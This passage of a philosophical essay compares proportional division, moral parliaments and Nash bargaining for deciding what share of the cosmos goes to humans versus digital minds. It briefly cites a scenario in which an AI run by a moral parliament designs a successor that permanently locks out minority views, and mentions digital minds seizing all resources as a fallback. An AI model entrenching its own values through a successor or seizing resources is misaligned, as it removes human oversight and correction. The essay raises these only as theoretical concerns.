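As Lloyd admits, proportional division takes no account of how much is at stake on one view compared with another. If a person moves her credence from one theory to a version of it on which everything matters a hundred times more, maximising expected choiceworthiness will favour that theory far more often, but the property rights approach will recommend exactly what it did before.

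Lloyd replies that there are no facts about how the stakes on different theories compare. For example, suppose that one unit of total happiness matters as much on total utilitarianism as one unit of average happiness does on average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average happiness. Then raising the population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness matters 12 billion times as much on the total view as on the average view, which is hard to believe. A different exchange rate would only produce absurd results in other cases.

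If Lloyd is right, nobody can say that losing 0.49 on the impartial view is worse than losing 0.0011 on the human-centred view, because that would require comparing the two views. But Lloyd's example shows only that no single exchange rate suits two very different theories in every case. A person might still be able to judge a choice as lopsided as this one. The impartial loss is about 450 times the other, so a very rough comparison would be enough to reject the even split.

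Deals over time allow some sensitivity to stakes, since a representative can trade influence over choices that matter little to her for influence over those that matter more. Such deals are less useful here because the division of the cosmos is plausibly the most important choice either representative will ever face, and the impartial representative may have nothing else of comparable value to offer in exchange.

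Ignoring stakes also has the advantage of preventing fanaticism. Plant imagines a donor who can save a child from malaria or fund a charity that claims to save souls from eternal damnation. She has almost no credence in the religion behind the second charity, but if it is true, the stakes are astronomically higher. Maximising expected choiceworthiness may require her to give the second charity everything, while internal bargaining would have her give it a trivial amount. If galaxies were divided in proportion to credence, a view with one-in-a-million credence would get 20,000 of them, however high the stakes would be if it were true.

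### Grouping the views

Unlike My Favourite Theory, proportional division does not depend on how finely a person distinguishes her views. If she splits the human-centred view into three variants, their credences still add up to 50%, and so do their shares. Plant counts this in favour of internal bargaining.

She could still go wrong when setting her credences. Lloyd describes research on investors who spread their savings evenly over whatever funds they are offered. They often put four-fifths of their money in bonds when offered four bond funds and one stock fund, and four-fifths in stocks when offered four stock funds and one bond fund. Similarly, someone who lists three arguments for favouring humans and one for impartiality might reserve three-quarters of the cosmos for humans. Lloyd agrees that the investors seem irrational, but reports that the intuition in favour of splitting between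 moral theories holds up much better on reflection. That is only one philosopher's intuition, and it concerns charitable donations, where an even split rarely looks as wasteful as it does here.

### Moral doubts and factual doubts

People who are unsure only of the facts do not usually divide their resources in proportion to the probabilities. Suppose a committed total utilitarian thinks there is a 50% chance that digital minds feel nothing. If they do have feelings, they would be 120 times as efficient as humans at turning resources into well-being. Their expected well-being is then 60 times that of humans for the same resources, so she should give them everything. But if she were sure that digital minds had feelings and gave 50% credence to the view that only human well-being matters, the proportional rule would give humans half.

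Kaczmarek and colleagues offer two reasons for treating moral doubts differently from gambles. The first is that a gambler can measure every outcome in dollars, but two moral theories may have no common unit. The second is that they find it more attractive to look for a good compromise between theories than for a good bet on which is right. Lloyd adds that a gambler who maximises expected winnings will almost certainly profit over many rolls of a die, because good and bad luck average out. Moral mistakes don't average out, because a theory that is wrong about one choice will be wrong about every choice of the same kind.

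The argument from repeated bets has little force here, because the cosmos will be divided only once, so factual mistakes about digital minds would not average out either. The other two reasons are better, but they require a clear line between moral and factual doubt, which is hard to draw for digital minds. Someone who doubts that a program's pain "really counts" may not know whether they doubt that the program feels anything or that such feelings matter. Under the proportional rule, who gets 10 billion galaxies could depend on which doubt it is.

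### Why should a view own anything?

Lloyd defends the idea of ownership by comparing moral uncertainty to scarcity. When a society has too few resources to satisfy everyone, one solution is to give each person a fair share and let people trade. A morally uncertain person likewise feels pulled in different directions by parts of herself and has too few resources to satisfy them all. If she gave each part a fair share and let them trade, no part could complain that the others had taken over.

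But a market is only as fair as the shares people start with, and the comparison does not show that a view's fair share equals our credence in it. Credence could instead determine each side's weight in a negotiation. Lloyd shows that Nash bargaining can then reproduce the proportional split if both views are linear in resources, but generally not if one of them satiates. The human share therefore depends greatly on which of these roles credence plays.

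The comparison also works less well for the cosmos than for Jane because nobody owns the galaxies yet. Jane already owns her fortune, so it makes sense to ask how she should divide it among the theories she finds plausible. If groups of people eventually own the galaxies, total utilitarians who hold half could fill that half with digital minds, and no one would need to explain how a moral view can own property. But each group's share would then depend on law, wealth, size or power, and there is no reason to expect it to match anyone's credences.

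## What human share would a moral parliament vote for?

The split could also be decided by a moral parliament, an imagined assembly in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates bargain and vote. The human share depends heavily on the voting rule. With two views, a majority vote gives humans either everything or nothing. If the delegates expect the outcome to be decided by a lottery weighted by votes, both sides have a reason to compromise, but at equal credences they could agree on any human share from about 0.001% to 50%.

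### From a blog post to a procedure

Nick Bostrom first suggested the moral parliament in 2006 and developed it with the philosopher Toby Ord. His blog post *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (Bostrom 2009) described it as a metaphor that seemed to get things roughly right. His example is a person with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. Her egoist delegates would win most votes, but the utilitarian ones could give up influence on minor issues to get their way on the few they consider vital. She might donate part of her income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly.

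Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, turned the metaphor of a moral parliament into a procedure. A person facing a choice gives each moral view seats in proportion to her credence in it, so 40% credence means 40 seats out of 100. The delegates then negotiate, and can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options or agree to back a compromise. Each delegate casts one vote on each motion, believing that each option will win with a probability equal to its share of the votes (proportional chances voting). In fact, the option with the most votes wins, and the person acts on it.

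The delegates must not know about this last step. Suppose the impartial view has 60 seats and the human-centred view has 40. If the 60 knew that the largest bloc wins, they could vote to give humans nothing. If they expect a lottery, they face a 40% chance that humans get everything, so they have good reason to offer humans a share. Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, make the same point about real groups, that if a majority vote follows when talks fail, the majority can wait for the vote. Real politicians would soon notice the deception, but we can stipulate that imaginary delegates believe in the lottery. Using a plurality vote instead of an actual lottery also avoids having to act on an option that almost no delegate supported.

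The trick protects a minority only if the talks succeed, as Newberry and Ord's own example shows. Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that the welfare of pigs but not clams matters too, 10% that all animals' welfare matters, and 20% in a view that forbids eating pork. She would benefit most from the pie and least from the curry. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably choose the curry, since no delegate strongly objects to it. But curry is the worst option for the 40 delegates who count only human welfare, so they would do better to vote for the pie and risk losing. The 20 anti-pork delegates can accept either of the other dishes. If they voted for curry, the pie would win with 40 votes against 30 each for the linguine and the curry, although Kira has 60% credence that eating it is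 wrong. Trading votes on other motions might prevent this.

### Majority and plurality votes

In the two-view model, majority rule gives humans nothing while the impartial view holds most of the seats, and 100% once credence in the human-centred view passes one half. The size of each side's gain or loss makes no difference. With k at 1/90,000, a human-centred majority would take the second half of the cosmos, 10 billion galaxies, even though this would raise its score by only about 0.00001. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, consider voting theory a poor fit for views that measure how much better one option is than another, as both views here do.

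Adding a third view changes the result. Suppose that on this view the ideal human share is 10%, and a split is worse the further it is from 10%. Suppose also that the impartial and human-centred views have 40 seats each and the new view has 20. In a head-to-head vote, 10% beats any other share by 60 to 40. The human-centred delegates join the new view's delegates in preferring it to any smaller share, and the impartial delegates join them in preferring it to any larger one. When the delegates are ordered by preferred share, the middle one wants 10%. The economist Duncan Black showed that the middle voter's favourite wins whenever each voter has one favourite point on a scale and likes options less the further they are from it.

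The exact credences hardly matter as long as neither larger bloc has a majority. With 49.5% credence in each of the original views and 1% in the new one, humans would still get 10%, so a view the person considers very unlikely would determine what happens to 20 billion galaxies. This is about as hard to accept as fanaticism, although here the view is decisive because it is in the middle, not because of any claim about enormous stakes.

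Under plurality voting, an option gains no advantage from being in the middle. If "nothing for humans" has 40 seats, a 10% share has 20 and "everything for humans" has 40, the two extremes tie and the 10% share comes last. Plurality voting also penalises views that split into variants. Suppose a person has 60% credence in impartial views, divided evenly among three that each favour filling the cosmos with a different kind of digital mind. If each bloc votes for its own kind, each gets 20 votes, and the 40 human-centred delegates win everything for humans.

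Delegates who knew the real voting rule would unite to prevent this. Newberry and Ord's delegates have less reason to unite, because they expect a lottery in which the three blocs already have a combined 60% chance of winning. Newberry and Ord say that their parliament, unlike My Favourite Theory, doesn't depend on how finely a person divides her views into variants. But they have in mind variants that agree about the choice at hand, and these three blocs agree only about humans.

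### Leaving the split to chance

If the parliament really used proportional chances voting and the delegates did not negotiate, each would vote for their favourite option. At equal credences, humans would have an equal chance of getting everything or nothing, and each side's expected score would be about 0.5. In the three-view example, humans would have a 40% chance of getting nothing, a 20% chance of getting a tenth and a 40% chance of getting everything. Their share would average 42%, but no possible outcome is close to that.

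The lottery does give a minority some influence. Under majority rule, Heitzig and Simmons point out, a faction with 49% of the votes may be unable to affect any decision. But in their view, chance-based methods are fair mainly because luck evens out over many decisions, and few people would want newlyweds to toss a coin for control of the household. Dividing the cosmos looks much more like the newlyweds' coin toss than like a long series of everyday choices.

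Heitzig and Simmons also estimated how much voter satisfaction such methods sacrifice. They simulated over 2.5 million group decisions and scored each voter's satisfaction from 0% for their least favourite option to 100% for their favourite. Average satisfaction was around 67% under most of the majority-style methods, 57% under a plain lottery and 61% under two methods that use chance but reward compromise. The simulations modelled people making ordinary decisions, and compromise on average recovered less than half of the satisfaction lost under the lottery. Compromise does far better in the two-view model, where a guaranteed human share of 1% nearly doubles both sides' expected scores.

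### Which splits both sides would accept

Each side should accept any split that is better for it than the lottery it expects if the talks fail. Let p be the credence in the human-centred view. The impartial delegates expect a score of 1 − p from the lottery, so they prefer any guaranteed human share below p. The human-centred delegates expect p/(1 + k), because even the whole cosmos scores only 1/(1 + k) on their view. They prefer a guaranteed share h if

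h/(h + k) > p/(1 + k), which means h > pk/(1 − p + k).

At equal credences and k = 1/90,000, both sides prefer a guaranteed split to the lottery if the human share is between about 0.0011% (1/90,002) and one half. The table gives the limits for other credences, with the number of galaxies in brackets.

| Credence in the human-centred view | Smallest share its delegates would accept | Largest share the impartial delegates would accept |
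|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.000011% (2,200) | 1% (200 million) |
| 10% | 0.00012% (25,000) | 10% (2 billion) |
| 50% | 0.0011% (220,000) | 50% (10 billion) |
| 90% | 0.01% (2 million) | 90% (18 billion) |
| 99% | 0.11% (22 million) | 99% (19.8 billion) |

The upper limit always equals the credence, so the proportional split gives humans the largest share that the impartial side would accept. At any credence between 0.01% and 90%, both sides would accept the 0.01% share that Shulman and Bostrom discuss. That makes it a robust compromise, but many other shares are also acceptable over a wide range of credences. In the three-view example, the original two sides would both accept any share between 0.0017% and 42%, which includes the third view's ideal of 10%.

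The lower limit depends on how quickly the human-centred view satiates. If credences are equal and k is small enough for the Milky Way alone to score 0.9, the human-centred delegates would accept any human share over a ninth of a galaxy, and the impartial delegates would still accept one as high as 10 billion galaxies. If the human-centred view is linear, the two limits meet at p. Both sides value a human share of exactly p as much as the lottery, so neither gains from a deal, though they might agree to that share anyway. If they don't, the secret plurality vote gives everything to the larger bloc, and the human share again jumps when p passes one half.

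With satiation, too many deals are possible. If the impartial delegates could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, they would offer humans barely more than 0.0011%, whereas the human-centred delegates would ask for nearly 50%, about 45,000 times as much. The procedure does not specify who makes the offer, so the parliament needs a further rule, such as the Nash bargaining solution, to choose within this range.

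The delegates would also have to keep their promises. Suppose all 100 agree on a human share of 1%. An impartial delegate who secretly votes for zero believes this creates a 1% chance that humans get nothing, which she considers slightly better than keeping the agreement. A human-centred delegate is similarly tempted to vote for giving humans everything. If they all give in, the agreement fails and they are left with the lottery.

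Heitzig and Simmons designed a voting method, MaxParC, that deals with this problem through conditional promises. A voter who rates an option at 40 promises to approve it if fewer than 40% of voters withhold their approval. After working out which promises take effect, the method draws one ballot at random, and the winner is whichever option approved on that ballot has the most approvals overall. If every delegate rated the 1% share above zero, all of them would approve it and it would be certain to win. If one side refused, the other side's low ratings would not count as approval, so its voters would lose nothing by having offered. But human-centred delegates could still refuse to approve 1% in the hope of getting 10%, so the method makes it safe to offer an agreement but doesn't determine which agreement the delegates reach.

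### Stakes, fanaticism and compromise

Newberry and Ord's main argument for the parliament is that it does not need intertheoretic comparisons. Each view's power comes from its seats alone. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a paper on training AI systems, calls this principle *Proportional Say*: a theory's influence should depend on credence in it and not on the scale of its scores. The two-view model satisfies the principle. If every impartial score were a million times larger, the limits in the table would stay the same, because each side compares a deal only with its own prospects in the lottery. Moss (2025), in *What are the key uncertainties that are well-suited to a parliamentary approach?*, likewise sees the approach as most useful when values are hard to combine in a single calculation, or when a person wants to take account of views in which she has little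 credence.

For the same reason, a view gets no extra seats for having enormous stakes, which is Newberry and Ord's answer to fanaticism. It can still do surprisingly well if the other side gains little from further resources. Suppose a person has a one-in-a-million credence in the impartial view. Her human-centred delegates barely value the last few per cent of the cosmos, so they would rather give up as much as 8% of it, over 1.6 billion galaxies, than accept a one-in-a-million chance of humans getting nothing. They lose very little by their own standards, so this is not fanaticism in the usual sense, but a tiny credence can still have very large effects. If the credences were reversed, the human-centred view could get at most a millionth of the cosmos.

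Ignoring scale also has a drawback. In the LessWrong discussion *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, one contributor imagines a person facing a single choice between two options. One option is marginally better according to the slightly more probable theory, but vastly worse according to the other theory. With no compromise available and no other votes to trade, the more probable theory's delegates win. The contributor suggests taking into account how strongly the delegates feel. Another would have the delegates negotiate before they know which decisions will come up. A third proposes dummy motions that never take effect, so that the delegates who care more would have something to trade.

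Newberry and Ord also claim that the parliament finds compromises that maximising expected choiceworthiness tends to miss. They consider two options, each excellent on one theory and barely tolerable on the other, and plot them on a graph with one theory's scores on each axis. Maximising expected choiceworthiness amounts to sliding a straight line in from the top right until it touches an option. The line's slope depends on the credences and on how the theories compare. Whatever its slope, the line reaches one of the extreme options before any compromise below the segment joining them. Newberry and Ord say that it reaches a compromise above the segment first only for a narrow range of slopes. They believe a parliament could choose either kind of compromise.

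Their own voting rule makes this doubtful for compromises below the line. The lottery the delegates expect is a mixture of the two extremes, so it lies on the line. Any compromise below the line is therefore worse than the lottery for at least one side, and that side would refuse it. A dislike of gambling wouldn't change this in the two-view model, because the scores there already include attitudes to gambling.

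Compromises above the line are easier to find than Newberry and Ord imply, at least when one view satiates. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that maximising expected choiceworthiness can recommend splitting a budget if spending on one cause brings diminishing returns. In the two-view model, it gives something to both sides unless one view counts for about 90,000 times as much as the other in credence and stakes combined. If both views are linear, maximising expected choiceworthiness does go to extremes, but in that case no split is better for both views, so a parliament couldn't find one either.

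### Cycles and the agenda

Majority votes can also form a cycle, in which every option loses to some other option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* traces this paradox to the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785. No cycle occurs if everyone's preferences over the human share have a single peak, as in the three-view example. But a person could reasonably take seriously a view whose preferences have more than one peak. Suppose three views have equal credence, and the options are giving humans nothing, half or everything.

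- On the impartial view, nothing is best, then half, then everything.
- On a view that values human independence above all, everything is best. Nothing comes second, because it would be better for humanity to end than to live at the mercy of digital minds, and half comes last.
- On a view that favours sharing but leans towards humans, half is best, then everything, then nothing.

By two votes to one, a human share of 0% beats 50%, 50% beats 100%, and 100% beats 0%. Whoever sets the order of votes can therefore choose the human share, because the option left until the final vote wins. For example, if the parliament first votes on 0% against 50%, 0% wins and then loses to 100%.

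Cycles also appear when the delegates disagree about which digital minds should exist. Suppose one-third of the delegates want as much as possible for humans, one-third for blissful digital minds and one-third for wise digital minds. An even three-way split loses to a plan that gives humans and blissful minds half each. That plan loses to one that gives humans 60% and wise minds 40%, which loses to one that gives each kind of digital mind half and humans nothing. Two-thirds of the delegates support each change, even though the human share rises from a third to 60% and then falls to zero.

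Newberry and Ord accept that such cycles are a major theoretical defect, but reply that any rule that avoids fanaticism may have some such defect. They cite Nick Beckstead's argument, originally about factual uncertainty, that every approach is reckless about tiny chances of huge gains, is too timid to pursue them, or has cyclical preferences. This is a fair defence against someone who thinks a rival rule has no faults, but it doesn't help a person who has to choose between nothing, half and everything for humans. It also leaves open whether some timidity would be better than cycles.

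A related problem arises when the parliament takes decisions one at a time. Gustafsson abandoned My Favourite Theory because it can lead to a series of choices that every theory rates as worse than an alternative. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, he argues that several other rules that avoid intertheoretic comparisons have the same flaw. Newberry and Ord concede that their parliament can make a similar mistake. Negotiating more decisions together reduces the risk, but in the extreme case the delegates would have to settle a person's whole life in one sitting, which is too complicated to be practical.

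Newberry and Ord suggest choosing the parliament's motions by common sense, guided by the standards of decision theory. They point out that rival rules also take the list of options as given. But a parliament that votes on options in pairs also needs to set the order of the votes, since the order can affect the result. In a comment quoted in the LessWrong discussion, Bostrom admits that he and Ord had not defined how the parliament sets its agenda.

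Some motions could also threaten the parliament itself. Another contributor to the discussion imagines an AI that follows such a parliament and is designing a more powerful successor. A majority could vote for a successor that represents only their own views, permanently excluding the other delegates. Participants in two workshops tried and failed to find a voting system that reliably prevents this. It might help if delegates expected a lottery, because those who don't yet know which side will get the chance to exclude the other have some reason to ban such motions in advance. But a delegate who expects to get that chance first might refuse to agree to the ban. If such a parliament divided the cosmos, a promise to reserve galaxies for humans would be unreliable unless human-centred delegates kept their seats.

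### The missing rules of negotiation

Bostrom also wants to forbid blackmail, but he has no full definition of it. The ban matters because the range of acceptable splits depends on what happens if the talks fail. The limits above assume that each side would then vote for its own favourite. If the human-centred delegates could instead threaten to vote for something the impartial delegates consider even worse than an all-human cosmos, such as creating vast numbers of suffering digital minds, the impartial delegates might accept a human share of well over half.

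Kaczmarek and colleagues call the moral parliament an early and still underdeveloped proposal, as part of their case for using a market instead. Newberry and Ord do not claim to have a complete theory. They describe the parliament as a family of possible solutions and acknowledge that fully specifying the best one may be as hard as working out the ideal form of government, but they regard this as a challenge to overcome rather than a decisive objection.

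The family of moral parliaments is so broad that it includes most of the rival approaches. Newberry and Ord show that My Favourite Theory is a parliament in which the largest party has absolute power. My Favourite Option is one in which delegates approve every option they consider permissible and make no deals. Maximising expected choiceworthiness is one in which delegates honestly score each option and the highest total wins. Treating these rules as parliaments makes them easier to compare, but it also means that a moral parliament could choose almost any human share, depending on its rules.

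Bostrom and Ord's version differs from these rivals by including negotiation. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion therefore proposes starting from models of bargaining rather than voting. Another suggests that if the negotiation fails, a lottery weighted by credence in each theory should choose among the theories' favourite options. Votes would then matter only as a threat, and a bargaining formula would determine the human share.

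## What human share does Nash bargaining give?

If the two sides negotiate instead of voting, a bargaining formula can pick one split from the wide range that both would accept. The best-known formula is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash published in 1950. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply it to moral uncertainty. They do not discuss digital minds, but in the illustrative two-view model, their method gives humans about 0.33% of all resources, or 66 million galaxies, when both views have equal credence. This figure depends on what is assumed to happen if the talks fail, and other plausible assumptions give humans as little as 0.03% or as much as half.

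### Multiplying the gains

The parties are imagined representatives of the moral views. Each of them compares a proposed deal with the disagreement point, or fallback, which is the outcome if they reach no agreement. Her gain is the deal's score on her view minus the fallback's score. Nash's original solution is the deal with the largest product of gains. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also raise each gain to the power of the credence in that view. If p is the credence in the human-centred view, the parties choose the split with the largest value of

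(human-centred gain)ᵖ × (impartial gain)¹⁻ᵖ.

In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, one deal gives two parties a gain of 4 each, and another gives them gains of 2 and 6. The totals are equal, but the parties choose the even deal because the product of its gains is higher, at 16 rather than 12. Multiplying all of the second party's scores by ten would change the products to 160 and 120, and they would still choose the even deal. Adding a constant to her scores would not change the choice either, because the constant cancels out when she subtracts her fallback score. The method therefore needs no common unit of value, and a view on which everything matters a billion times more gets the same deal.

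Duplicating a view also makes no difference if the product is weighted by credence. Suppose a person has 50% credence in the human-centred view, then redescribes it as two identical views with 25% each. The same gain now appears twice in the product, each time raised to the power 0.25, which is equivalent to including it once, raised to the power 0.5. In their market model, Kaczmarek and colleagues use Nash's unweighted product, because credence already determines how much each representative owns. Two identical human-centred representatives would make the same gain count twice in that model, so a person would have to merge identical views before bargaining.

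Multiplication may look like an arbitrary way to combine gains. Nash's argument for it was that no other rule satisfies four conditions:

- Changing the units in which one party's scores are expressed does not change the deal.
- The parties never settle on a deal if another would be better for one of them and no worse for the other.
- Parties with the same scores and the same fallback get the same gain.
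- Removing an option that the parties would not have chosen does not change their choice.

To prove this, we can choose units in which the deal with the largest product of gains gives each party a gain of 1. If the parties can also agree to lotteries between deals, no available deal can give them a combined gain of more than 2, because adding a small chance of a deal that did would raise the product above 1. If every deal with a combined gain of up to 2 were available, the parties would be in identical positions, so they would settle on a gain of 1 each. Removing the extra deals doesn't change that choice. In the weighted version, the condition about equal treatment applies only to views with equal credence.

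The formula also fills a gap in the moral parliament, which has no rule about who makes the first offer. In some bargaining models, the parties take turns making offers. As the delay between offers shrinks, so does the advantage of going first, and the agreement approaches Nash's solution.

### If neither view satiates

If both views are linear and the fallback scores zero on each, the same as that view's worst split, the product is hᵖ(1 − h)¹⁻ᵖ, which is largest when h = p. Each view gets a share equal to its credence, so at equal credence humans get half of the cosmos, as they do under proportional division.

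This is a special case of a result that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove for any choice between two basic options and the lotteries between them. If the disagreement point gives each view its worst outcome, the Nash solution gives each view the same score as a credence-weighted lottery between the views' favourite options, which they call the "random dictator". If the only choices were everything for humans and everything for digital minds, the Nash solution at equal credence would be a coin toss between them, whether or not the human-centred view satiated.

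With linear views, each side keeps its fallback, which is what it would have had without a deal, and they divide the rest by credence. For example, if the fallback gives humans 30% of resources and leaves the rest unused, then with equal credence humans get 30% plus half of the remaining 70%, or 65%.

### If the human-centred view satiates

When a good compromise is available, the Nash solution no longer follows the credences one for one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider two extreme options, each scoring 1 on one view and 0 on the other, and a third option that scores 0.7 on both. If the fallback scores 0 on both views, the Nash solution is the third option whenever the credence in each view is between 30% and 70%.

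When the human-centred view satiates, the cosmos offers far better compromises than that. With a fallback of zero for both sides, the quantity to maximise is

[h/(h + k)]ᵖ × (1 − h)¹⁻ᵖ.

At the best split, a slight increase in h raises the first factor and lowers the second in exactly the same proportion. This gives the equation

(1 − p)h² + kh − pk = 0.

Because k is tiny, the middle term hardly matters unless one of the credences is also tiny, so h is approximately √(pk/(1 − p)). At equal credence, this is √k, or 1/300 when k = 1/90,000, the value that fits Shulman and Bostrom's guess. The table gives the exact solutions.

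| Credence in the human-centred view | Human share h | Galaxies | Human-centred score | Impartial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.033% | 6.6 million | 0.967 | 0.9997 |
| 10% | 0.11% | 22 million | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| 50% | 0.33% | 66 million | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| 90% | 0.99% | 199 million | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| 99% | 3.3% | 652 million | 0.9997 | 0.967 |

Every row scores above 0.96 on both views. This is because, with a fallback of zero, the formula compares percentage changes in the scores. Increasing the human share from 0.01% to 0.1% raises the human-centred score by about 10% and lowers the impartial one by less than 0.1%. Going from 0.1% to 1% raises the first by 1% and lowers the second by 0.9%, so the two changes nearly cancel. Going from 1% to 10% raises the first by 0.1% and lowers the second by 9%.

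Credence has much less influence than it does under proportional division. As credence in the human-centred view rises from 10% to 90%, the human share rises ninefold but stays below 1%. Humans would get half of everything only if a person had 99.998% credence in that view. A share of 0.01%, which Shulman and Bostrom use in their policy C, corresponds to a credence of only about 0.1%. If the fallback is zero on both views, someone who takes the human-centred view at all seriously would therefore have to reserve more than 0.01% for humans.

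The square root also makes the human share less sensitive to k. If the Milky Way alone would score 0.9 on the human-centred view, k is 2 million times smaller than 1/90,000, but the human share at equal credence is only about 1,400 times smaller, or about 47,000 galaxies. The shape of the curve matters too. If the human-centred score follows 1 − e^(−h/c), which levels off faster, with c chosen so that 0.01% still scores 0.9, the human share at equal credence falls from 0.33% to 0.044%. If the score instead rose in a straight line and reached its maximum at a share of 0.011%, humans would get exactly that share. All three curves fit Shulman and Bostrom's single estimate, but the resulting shares differ by up to a factor of 30.

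### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

The most contested of Nash's conditions is that removing an unchosen option does not change the outcome. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt report an old objection, that a party's aspirations may depend on the best outcome she could have hoped for. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution takes this into account by giving each party the same fraction of her largest possible gain. It replaces the disputed condition with a monotonicity condition, which requires roughly that better options for one party never leave her worse off.

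The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can disagree. Suppose that both views are linear, credences are equal, the fallback is zero, and the human share cannot exceed 60%. The Nash solution still gives humans 50%, since that split remains available. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, the human-centred side's maximum is now 0.6, so h/0.6 must equal 1 − h, and the human share h falls to 37.5%.

With the satiating human-centred view and no limit, they agree exactly. The highest possible human-centred score is 1/(1 + k), so equal fractions require

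h(1 + k)/(h + k) = 1 − h, which simplifies to h² + 2kh − k = 0.

Nash's formula gives the same equation at equal credence, and so the same 0.33%. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the two sides' options in this model are symmetric when each view's scores run from 0 to 1. Any rule that doesn't depend on units, wastes nothing and treats equal parties equally must therefore give the same answer. The faster-levelling curve removes the symmetry, and Kalai–Smorodinsky then gives humans 0.035% against Nash's 0.044%. This difference is still small compared with the effect of the curve.

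### What if the talks fail?

A party that would do well without a deal can hold out for more. Let the fallback score d_H on the human-centred view and d_I on the impartial view. At equal credence, the parties maximise

[h/(h + k) − d_H] × (1 − h − d_I),

and the solution is

h = √(k(1 + k − d_I)/(1 − d_H)) − k, or approximately √(k(1 − d_I)/(1 − d_H)).

The human share therefore depends on how much each side still stands to gain.

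| What happens without a deal | d_H | d_I | Human share | Galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing of value to either side | 0 | 0 | 0.33% | 66 million |
| A coin toss decides who gets everything | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33% | 66 million |
| Humans are 95% satisfied and digital minds get nothing | 0.95 | 0 | 1.5% | 298 million |
| Humans get nothing and the impartial score is 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.03% | 6.4 million |
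| Each side gets half of the resources | 0.99998 | 0.5 | 50% | 10 billion |

In the third row, the human-centred side would score 0.95 if humans held just 0.021% of resources and the rest went unused. Its representative therefore has little left to gain, so she can insist on 1.5% for humans. The fourth row could describe digital minds seizing everything and wasting 1% in the process. Humans then get 1/46 of their share in the third row.

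A coin-toss fallback leaves the human share at 0.33% because it halves what each side still stands to gain. An equal-division fallback raises the share to 50%. The two fallbacks are equally good on the impartial view, but on the human-centred view a coin toss scores 0.5 and a guaranteed half scores 0.99998. With half guaranteed, the human-centred view's representative has almost nothing to gain, and no split can improve on the fallback for both sides.

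*Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty* (Hänni and Popper, 2023) points out that any choice made by Nash's formula also maximises some weighted sum of the views' scores. In the two-view model at equal credence, the weight on the human-centred score relative to the impartial score is approximately (1 − d_I)/(1 − d_H). With a fallback of zero for both sides, a point on each view counts equally. With the fallback that leaves humans 95% satisfied, a human-centred point counts 20 times as much as an impartial one, and with equal division as the fallback, it counts 22,500 times as much. So although the formula doesn't require anyone to compare the two views directly, choosing a fallback has the same effect on the split as choosing an exchange rate between them.

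### Choosing a fallback for an imaginary negotiation

In a real negotiation, there is a fact about what would happen without agreement, such as a strike or a war, though perhaps nobody knows it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accept that bargaining between one person's moral views is a metaphor, and that there may be no such fact in that case. They suggest several candidates for the fallback, or disagreement point, including each view's worst outcome, the random dictator lottery and doing nothing, and propose choosing whichever gives the most satisfactory theory. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe this as treating the disagreement point as a free variable. Hänni and Popper similarly note that the approach yields a range of solutions until someone fixes the disagreement point.

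The freedom to choose the fallback is a serious weakness here, because a person who already favours some human share could find a fallback that produces it. Each candidate fallback therefore needs a justification that doesn't depend on the share it produces.

Using each view's worst outcome as the fallback is simple, but the worst outcome depends on which options are on the list. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of a grant-maker, Abdullah, who splits his credence equally between utilitarianism for all species and utilitarianism for humans only. Cash transfers score 10 on both views. Eradicating a disease that affects humans and some animals scores 15 on the all-species view and 9 on the humans-only view, and leaflets promoting veganism score 20 and 0. With the worst score on each view as the fallback, disease eradication wins. Then a fourth applicant proposes to inject rats with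 random chemicals, which scores −50 and 0. Nobody would fund this, but it lowers the worst all-species score from 10 to −50. The product of the gains over the fallback is now 60 × 10 = 600 for cash transfers and 65 × 9 = 585 for disease eradication, so Abdullah switches to cash transfers.

The problem in the rat experiment also arises when dividing the cosmos. Filling the cosmos with suffering digital minds could easily score −1 on the impartial view. If that were the fallback, and it scored 0 on the human-centred view, humans would get everything when the human-centred view is linear and has 50% credence. With satiation, the human share would rise only from 0.33% to 0.47%. To avoid this problem, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose setting the fallback at each view's worst score among efficient options, meaning those where no alternative scores higher on one view without scoring lower on another.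 In the two-view model, every split is efficient, so the fallback is zero on both views.

If the fallback is that nobody settles the cosmos, the result is almost the same. The impartial score is then zero. With k at 1/90,000, humans confined to the solar system also score practically zero, so their share is again 0.33%. If humans would instead be 80% satisfied with the solar system, as in Forethought's illustration, this fallback is good for them. It roughly doubles their share, but only from a tenth of a galaxy to a fifth, because k is so much smaller in this case.

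A lottery weighted by credence also gives 0.33% at equal credence. At other credences, credence should be counted only once. If it sets the lottery's odds, the gains should have equal weight in the product, and the human share is then close to that in the first table: about 0.11% at 10% credence and 1% at 90%. Using credence for both the odds and the weights would instead give about 0.04% and 3%.

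Kaczmarek and colleagues' market model uses equal division as its fallback. They consider this better justified than a fallback chosen for its results, but it assumes that each view is entitled to a share of the galaxies proportional to the credence in it, which is most of what the bargaining was supposed to settle.

Another option is to use the outcome that the parties could impose on each other. Shulman and Bostrom note that powerful agents with good alternatives may refuse to cooperate under a rule that gives them no more weight than anyone else. But they also warn that a rule based on bargaining power comes "perilously close" to "might makes right", and offers no guidance to people who want to help the vulnerable however weak they are. In the model, if digital minds could secure an impartial score of 0.9989 without a deal and leave humans with nothing, humans would get 0.01% at equal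 credence, as in policy C. This may be a realistic forecast of a settlement between real powers, but it is a poor guide for a person trying to respect two moral views, because a view is no less likely to be correct when its beneficiaries are weak.
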